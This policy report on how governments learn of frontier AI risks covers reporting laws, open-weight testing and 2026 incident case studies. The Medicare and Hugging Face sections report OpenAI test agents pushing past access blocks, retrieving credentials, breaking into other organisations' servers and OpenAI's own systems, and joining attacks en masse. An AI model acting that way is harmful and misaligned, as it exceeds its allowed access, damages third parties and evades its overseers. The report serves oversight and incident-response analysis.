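The institutes can test open-weight models without negotiating access. The American centre, CAISI, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of a model that DeepSeek released in April 2026. DeepSeek had put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. CAISI tested V4 Pro in fields that included computer security, software engineering and mathematics, and concluded that the lag was about eight months.

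Part of that difference may come from the choice of problems. A developer picks the benchmarks it reports, and its training data may contain the answers to public ones. CAISI included unpublished problems, which a model cannot have memorised. Any unit could do the same with a few hundred questions of its own, provided it never sends them to a model running on a company's servers, where the company could keep them.

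METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes the same distinction in its list of past evaluations. It marks the evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and the June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done with no company involvement. A tester that has a model's parameters on its own machines can remove the safeguards, repeat a run a hundred times and publish whatever it finds. It can also put the same questions to the same model a year later, which is often impossible with a commercial model because the company has changed or withdrawn it.

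The main cost is hardware. The largest open-weight models need a server full of expensive chips, which a unit can rent by the hour. The results apply only to the version that the developer published, not to whatever DeepSeek or Z.ai is training now. But even a government with no promises from any developer can start testing dangerous abilities this way within weeks. It can use the same test network later if a company agrees to bring a better model to it.

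## What the law makes developers report

A company can end a voluntary testing agreement at any time. A reporting law should be harder to end, but the first one for frontier models lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union and California now require developers to report on risks and accidents, and developers must also notify the EU of large training runs before they finish. Countries outside the EU and the United States receive little of this information.

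### What Washington collected until 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security.

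The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

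The order required owners of large computing clusters to report their clusters' location and computing power, starting at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model. Training runs usually get well under half of the theoretical speed, so in effect the order covered anyone who could train a reportable model within about a month.

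One clause directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The US government could then have known more about another country's AI companies than that country's own government did.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. Its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) confirms that the bureau collected answers but does not reveal them, because the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

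The proposed rule would have made the survey quarterly. Companies would have had to email the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and noted that virtually no model then in use had needed as many as 10²⁶ operations.

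President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. The government had received answers to a survey, but it never got the regular updates that would have shown a trend.

### What Trump asked for instead

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, sets deadlines for federal agencies but not for developers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

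News reports such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* often shorten this to 30 days before release. The difference matters for a model such as Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners. The order sets no minimum, so a single day of access would satisfy it.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because these centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Such checks would improve the tests, but a foreign government would still not know the threshold.

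The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and companies do have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The report also warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

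The US government has replaced mandatory reporting with voluntary sharing. The order covers cyber abilities but doesn't ask for information on training compute or internal deployment. The government may get to examine a finished model more closely than a survey would have allowed, but it has no legal right to be told that the next one is in training.

### The European Union's notice and its first requests

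The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the Union, wherever they are based. They must all keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can demand, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a tenth of the old American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

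Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice should normally be due before training starts or soon after. This is the closest requirement in force to the training run report that Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for Britain, but it requires much less information, because the company only has to show that its model meets the threshold.

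Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the parameters and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These duties also apply to developers that publish their models openly, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, so they can cover DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the Act's vaguer duties. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed. Meta refused in 2025. It is still bound by the Act but can show compliance in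 some other way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements only since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in touch with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

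The European Commission used its new powers within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to leading developers and asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content. Arab48 links the figure of 30 to the first set, but Mondaq is probably right because it describes the two sets in more detail.

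It is less certain that companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, and Article 91 obliges a provider to supply what the Commission asks for. But Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers misleadingly, and Mondaq describes the same rule for some requests about AI systems. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can itself evaluate the model.

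The requests followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story reporting that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act.

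Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The likely difficulty is internal deployment, because the Act's duties apply to models on the market. Recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these processes aren't essential to a product it offers others and don't affect people's rights. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If she is wrong, the EU's reporting requirements are weakest for internal deployment, which is the stage outsiders find hardest to observe.

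### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

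They must also publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new model. In the framework, they have to explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. Neither document has to include how much compute the company used, and no developer has to announce a training run.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over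 $1 billion in damage. On a literal reading, a developer may not have to report that its agent broke into another company's systems and copied files.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it after the governor signed it, bringing it close to California's law, including the $500 million threshold. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state text to follow. A unit should take deadlines and definitions from the current version of each, because New York's changed a good deal between passage and the final text.

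The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list candidates for challenge (Federal Register, 2025). The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development and replace them with federal audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to the consultancy EY. A national law could give the federal government more information than California gets now. But if the courts strike down SB 53 before Congress passes one, the only regular reports on internal deployment will stop.

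### One training run, day by day

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027. It has revenue above $500 million, has signed the European code and intends to sell the model in the EU. It settles the compute budget 30 days before training, trains at a steady pace for 100 days, and starts internal use on day 110. Trusted partners get the model on day 150 and the public gets it on day 170.

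The company performs 5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it passes the European threshold on day 2 and the Californian one on day 20.

| Day | Event | What the company owes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | Budget settled | Notice that the model will pass 10²⁵, by day −16 | European Commission |
| 0 | Training starts | Nothing further | – |
| 20 | Run passes 10²⁶ | Nothing further | – |
| 110 | Internal use starts | Summary of risks from internal use, by about day 200 on a quarterly schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
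| 120 | 30 days before partner release | Access to the model, if the NSA covers it and the company agrees | US federal agencies |
| 170 | Public release | Report on the model and its risks | European Commission |
| 170 | Public release | Transparency report and summary of training content | The public |

The company might argue that the two-week notice period starts only when the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice would then be due on day 16, still 154 days before release. Either way, the EU has a right to know about an American training run months before the US government does. Under Biden's order and the proposed rule, the US government could have learned of the run up to six months before it began.

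The summary California requires could arrive a month after the model's public release. If the developer sent the previous one just before day 110, the next would be due about three months later. The summaries would therefore be an unreliable source of early warning, even if the unit could read them.

Suppose that on day 130 an agent running the model escapes and breaks into a foreign company's servers, but hurts nobody. Under the European code, the developer would have five days to report it, if the Act covers a model that is not yet on the market. The developer might not have to report it to California. None of these laws requires the developer to tell the government of the country where the servers are.

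An EU member state doesn't automatically receive the notice that developers send to the Commission. Developers send incident reports to national authorities "as appropriate", and an authority investigating a high-risk AI system can ask the AI Office for information it cannot get itself. For anything else, a unit in a member state would have to ask through its government's representative on the European AI Board. It would have a decent case for asking, but it might not get an answer.

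A government outside the EU receives the same information as the public, most of it on day 170. California may pass its reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but its law does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments. From 2027, California will also publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. The Commission must keep a public list of systemic-risk models, though it may leave out trade secrets. This list could reveal a model earlier if the Commission added it promptly. Otherwise, a non-EU government has to rely on outside estimates of compute or on what the developer chooses to tell it.

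### What a compute threshold misses

Legislators chose compute because it used to predict capability well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) attributes this to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. During this stage, performance improves predictably with more compute and data.

Developers now get much of their progress from training done after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. A law that counts each stage separately can miss this. Commerce's proposed rule applied to any "training run" above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have argued that 8 × 10²⁵ of pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning were two runs, both exempt. SB 53 closes this gap by adding later training to the total. The European Act also counts cumulative compute, though Caputo thinks the phrase would have to be read quite broadly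 to capture what reasoning models gain.

Neither law counts the computing power used when someone runs a model. Reasoning models often do better when they work for longer before answering, so a customer who uses a hundred times as much computing power on each question may get a markedly more capable system with the same parameters and training compute.

Better algorithms weaken the threshold further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the compute needed would fall below the European threshold in a little over two years at the slowest rate and in under seven months at the fastest. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a particular threshold will stay useful, though even the slowest rate is fast compared with the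 pace of legislation.

This is less of a problem for a monitoring unit than for a regulator. The leading companies still train very large models, so a threshold of 10²⁶ will usually catch them, and a unit that follows eight companies by hand already knows who they are. The threshold misses a newcomer that reaches last year's frontier with less compute. By then the unit has had a year to study what such models can do, but the newcomer may be less careful about safeguards and does not have to report to anyone.

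Most of the proposed replacements are based on a model's capability or on the company developing it. The NSA's classified test measures what a model can do, but it needs a model to test, so it gives no notice of a training run. California's revenue threshold still applies when a company changes its methods, but it misses a small firm with a dangerous model. Caputo recommends more transparency, closer monitoring of data, algorithms and the computing power used to run models, and regulators with more expertise. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, would restrict research that makes training cheaper, which is far more than a reporting law needs.

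A combination of reporting triggers looks best for early warning. Developers would file a brief notice when they plan a large training run, and a fuller report when a model gets a strong test result or they start deploying it internally, regardless of how much compute it used. The European Act partly does this, since the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities.

### Employees as a source

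Employees see internal deployment as it happens, and can tell a regulator when a company's report leaves something out. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send a monthly update to the person who made the report.

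The protection leaves out most of the workforce. For example, an engineer who maintains the training cluster may notice something alarming but isn't covered if assessing risks is not part of the job. Other employment laws may help, but the engineer would need a lawyer to find out. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, staff will want to know whether they are protected before they report anything.

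A foreign unit is in an even worse position. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. American trade-secret law likewise gives immunity to people who confidentially report suspected crimes to American officials, but not to foreign ones. An employee who passes trade secrets to another country's government could be prosecuted for economic espionage. A unit that invites such leaks would endanger its sources and probably lose the companies' cooperation.

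In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. These measures may help staff in a developer's European offices. A unit in a member state could publish a plain guide to the reporting channels and refer anyone who approaches it to them. Outside the EU, the safer course is to read what employees lawfully publish and use it to decide what to ask the company.

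### Objections to reporting

Basic reporting places only a small burden on companies, though they complain of the cost. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or nine weeks' work for one person. The department wanted the rule, so the true figure may be several times higher, but the cost would still be trivial next to the price of a frontier training run. Companies have a better case when they complain of duplication, because a developer may soon have to file different accounts of one incident with the EU, California and New York on three deadlines. Governments could fix this by accepting a common form, which would also make it easier for a small country to ask for a copy.

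Concerns about trade secrets are harder to dismiss, because the size and timing of a training run would help a rival, and a developer can fairly ask why thirty governments need to know them. Existing laws address this with confidentiality rules. Commerce had to keep the answers it received secret, SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, and European officials have a legal duty to protect business secrets. These protections encourage companies to be frank, but they also keep the information from every government that is not a designated recipient. A small state would do better to ask for a few facts, such as whether a model above a given size is in training or in internal use, than for the full reports.

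Secret files can also leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hostile hackers, which is a good reason to keep anything a thief could use out of developers' reports. A stolen notice with a date, a compute figure and a contact name would do far less harm than stolen access to unreleased models, which some governments already have.

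The most serious worry is that nobody in government can make sense of the reports, so a warning could go unrecognised for months. A developer can comply with SB 53 by sending a summary that calls the risk low, and an emergency office used to earthquakes and wildfires may have no one who can tell whether that is true. The Commission has a better chance, since it has a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48, and is getting its own test environments. Commerce planned to have companies send a short notice and then answer specific questions from officials by a deadline, which would have suited a smaller office. Officials would still need to know what to ask, but two or three technical staff could work that out for a handful of companies.

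## The Australian Medicare breach: when a government is told

Australia hosts no frontier developer, and in 2026 it had no rule requiring AI companies to report incidents to it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and opened files that were not public. The government learned of this in September, when OpenAI sent an email. It has since tabled almost 100 pages of messages in parliament, which show fairly precisely how long each party knew about the breach before telling the next.

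### From the breach to the email

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had given the agent research questions to answer from published statistics. One was how much the government spends per person in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The agent went to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal blocked access to some of the data, but the agent got in anyway.

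Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which works from the tabled messages, puts the breach between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI didn't notice. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it began searching its records of earlier training and tests, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September.

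TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the breach to the email, but it combines an American date with an Australian one. With both dates in Canberra time, the gap was 83 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to tell Australia.

OpenAI attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. But the model did retrieve credentials, according to IT-Online's summary of *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, so a month of checking had not settled one of the first facts a security team would want to know.

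The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. But the portal still had the weakness, and an attacker could have found it during the month when OpenAI knew about it but the agency did not.

### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI wrote to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff checked it once a day. Services Australia's cybersecurity team first saw the message at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team began validating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it on 15 September. That same day, it told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-defence and signals-intelligence agency.

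The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on about 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute is the closest thing Australia has to a monitoring unit, but it had no part in discovering the breach or in the first response. It heard four days after the Signals Directorate did and three months after the breach happened.

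This could have happened without anyone at Services Australia doing anything unusual. The email described a "security vulnerability" that OpenAI had found while reviewing its models' activity, and it offered a briefing. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* points out that it signed off with "Best". An analyst who handles such tips all day would naturally check the flaw first. No procedure seems to have alerted the people who follow AI that an American company's model had broken into a government system.

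Even 36 hours may now be too long to leave a message waiting. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between a flaw's detection and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu* reports that his government had not been sure what the agent had done until a technical meeting with OpenAI two days earlier. Ministers' first account was still too optimistic. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". Four days later OpenAI said that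 a crime-statistics system in New South Wales had returned internal configuration and logs, and that it was unclear how much of what its agents took from a Victorian health system should have been open to them.

### What the portal recorded

Albanese said that blocks had come back telling the agent "no", so the portal did respond to the agent's actions. Such a refusal does not necessarily alert anyone, and no agency raised an alarm. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. An OpenAI executive later agreed with members of parliament that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

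The government has kept its full review secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the portal logged the intrusion and nobody checked the logs, or whether it logged nothing useful. An analyst could fix the first problem by searching the logs, but the second would require replacing the system.

By late May, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* had given agencies a general warning that frontier AI increased the danger from legacy systems, and the Medicare portal was a legacy system. ANAO, the national audit office, had earlier made ten recommendations on handling cyber incidents, which Services Australia accepted. It rated the agency's arrangements only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. The advisory was correct, but it evidently did not lead anyone to close the portal before June. A monitoring unit that issues such a warning should probably also ask each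 ministry for a list of its old public-facing systems.

### The hearing and the review

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. He said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company would now notify people before it fully understood what had happened.

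OpenAI was by then monitoring models in real time during tests, and Kwon said this had already let it alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This was presumably the hack that ABC News reported on 2 October in *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

The search for older cases is far larger. OpenAI was searching back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. Only the companies hold the data, so no outsider could have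 run either search.

The recommendations so far come from a separate rapid review led by the prime minister's department, in which the AI Safety Institute took part. The department's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered reporting duties, the obligations of AI firms and how news of an incident moves up through government. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all.

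The third is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the document creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers have promised more. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), they plan a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly", and independent assessments of models by the AI Safety Institute. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, though the government has not said how long they will have to report.

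The reviewers also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The federal police told the committee that they had not opened an investigation into the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Marles said the unpublished report makes clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". This is hard to reconcile with a breach the government might never have found by itself, and readers cannot check his claim without seeing the report.

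### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took four days to trace this attack after the disclosure, compared with 54 days to find one that nobody had complained about. It was faster mostly because Hugging Face had noticed something wrong and said so, which gave OpenAI a reason to look.

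A fuller account took much longer. On 24 July OpenAI promised a review but gave no date (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents. In the meantime, 15 state attorneys general had written to ask for details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

The reports contained facts that no outsider could have worked out. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports these details and, as its headline states, that the company had signs of trouble weeks earlier. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, quotes an unnamed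 OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally. One anonymous employee is thin evidence, but the claim is consistent with the Axios report.

METR and Redwood had less freedom than air-crash investigators, a comparison Fortune (2026) attributes to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. OpenAI limited the scope of their work and had not preserved about 10% of its agents' activity logs. Fortune calls for a regulator with the power to compel evidence. Such a regulator could widen the scope but could not recover logs that no longer exist.

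### What a monitoring unit could have seen

Suppose Australia had had a monitoring unit with good contacts in its own government and a correspondent at OpenAI. The table uses Canberra's date for the breach.

| Date | Event | Open to the unit | Only in OpenAI's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the Medicare portal | The portal's logs, if they recorded it and the agency shared them | Records linking the activity to its test |
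| 16–20 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and OpenAI traces it | The attack and who was behind it | Records of what its agents had done elsewhere |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the Medicare breach | Nothing, unless a contact talked | The breach itself |
| 26 August | Three reports on Hugging Face | The scale of that attack | The Medicare breach, known for two weeks |
| 10–15 September | Email arrives and staff confirm the flaw | The email, through Services Australia or the Signals Directorate | What else the agent had done |

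The unit's best opportunity came in late July, when it could have asked OpenAI which Australian sites its agents had visited during tests and which network addresses they had used. Services Australia could then have searched five or six weeks of logs for those addresses and perhaps found the breach before OpenAI did.

OpenAI might well have refused to tell a monitoring unit whether it knew of an Australian case. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it would not answer, according to Fortune (2026). A small foreign unit has less leverage than a member of Congress. If OpenAI had refused, the unit could still have told its minister that the company had declined to rule out an Australian case, and asked agencies to check their own logs.

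A second chance came on 1 September, when Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports that the breach did not come up. Altman may not have known about it, although his company had known for 20 days. A one-page brief from the unit could have prompted Marles to ask whether OpenAI's agents had entered any Australian system, and to request a written answer if Altman wasn't sure. An honest reply that day would have reached the government nine days before the email and 18 days before the prime minister's office heard.

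By 7 September, the European Commission had publicly confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, though European law sets deadlines for such reports. A unit that read the news could have seen that Hugging Face was not an isolated case, but it still had no way to learn that Australia was also affected.

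The last few days of the delay would have been the easiest to avoid. If Services Australia had followed a rule to forward any notice that mentioned an AI developer's model, the unit would have received this one on 11 September, about eight days before the AI Safety Institute did. Such a rule would not require legislation or OpenAI's cooperation.

### Disclosure through a coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 proposal by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, addresses whom a company should tell. In computer security, a researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately so that somebody can fix it before criminals learn of it. The paper adapts this practice to dual-use capabilities, the abilities of AI models that can serve both useful and dangerous ends.

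A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, a clearing house in the American government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and respond. For example, a report on a model that is good at breaking into networks would go to cyber-defence agencies. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture.

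An Australian version would almost certainly have shortened the nine days inside the government. OpenAI's staff would have had one address to write to, and whoever read the message would have known that the AI Safety Institute and the Signals Directorate both needed it.

It is less certain that the scheme would have shortened the 29 days before the email. OpenAI waited because it wanted to know more, and under a voluntary scheme it could have waited just as long. If a rule had given it three days from discovery to report, and the coordinator one more day to pass the report on, the institute would have heard on 16 August, 34 days earlier than it did. Most of that gain would have come from the three-day deadline. The scheme was also designed with American agencies in mind, so without a coordinator of its own Australia would have depended on the US government to forward the report.

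In the Hugging Face case, the attack was public within days, so a coordinator could have saved little time before 20 July. Asking every developer that was testing agents whether the attack was theirs might have saved a day or two. The coordinator could have done more during the 37 days before the reports came out, by passing OpenAI's preliminary findings to agencies and advising them to check their own systems.

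The scheme would have been most valuable before the company or the government had an incident to report. It covers capabilities, so OpenAI could have used it to report the warning signs it saw weeks before the July attack. Agencies might then have known that test agents were escaping in time to watch for them. But OpenAI would have had to recognise those signs as worth reporting, and it doesn't seem to have done so. A coordinator could also be overwhelmed by such reports, since OpenAI alone has had to notify more than 100 organisations.

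For the first 54 days, OpenAI had the evidence in its records but had not looked. Only closer monitoring of agents while they run, not a reporting channel, would have shortened that period. A unit can ask each developer on its list whether it monitors its test agents in real time and how long it keeps their logs.

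## Epoch AI's data centre tracking: measuring computing power from outside

No developer can hide a data centre that needs as much electricity as San Diego, so the research group Epoch AI can estimate developers' computing power without privileged access. It uses satellite images, local permits and company statements. By late November 2026, it covered 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these data centres account for 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 78%.

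In a separate study of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that industry's share of the computing power in its dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. Most governments therefore have to study privately owned machines, usually in another country.

### From cleared land to a count of chips

Epoch usually first hears of a site from news reports, commercial databases or social media, and the tip may name only a county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. The researchers also find sites by accident, and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for a Meta one.

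From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, except that it has rows of cooling units with large fans, a line of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation nearby. In China the substation is often inside a building, so analysts have to look for the cables coming out of it.

Permits provide some information that the pictures can't. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit. The application may give the number and size of the generators, a site plan and the owner's name. Backup capacity is often a fair guide to a site's peak power demand, but many of the largest new sites have much less backup than they would need to keep running. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and other countries differ more, so the method works best in the United States.

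Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool. Epoch counts the cooling units and their fans, measures the fans, and estimates cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

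Epoch AI then estimates IT power, which is the power available to servers, networking and storage, excluding cooling and other overheads. It divides the cooling capacity by a factor that allows for heat from lights and power supplies. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, and by 1.4 for most others, to get the site's total power. A site with 800 MW of IT power may therefore need more than 1 GW in total, so a claim that it has "reached a gigawatt" can be true of its total power but false of its IT power.

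To estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power, Epoch needs to know which chips it contains. If the company hasn't said, Epoch looks at what the owner was buying three months earlier, because it assumes a chip takes about that long to go from sale to operation. Epoch then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. It multiplies that number by the chip's maximum speed on the manufacturer's data sheet and expresses the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second.

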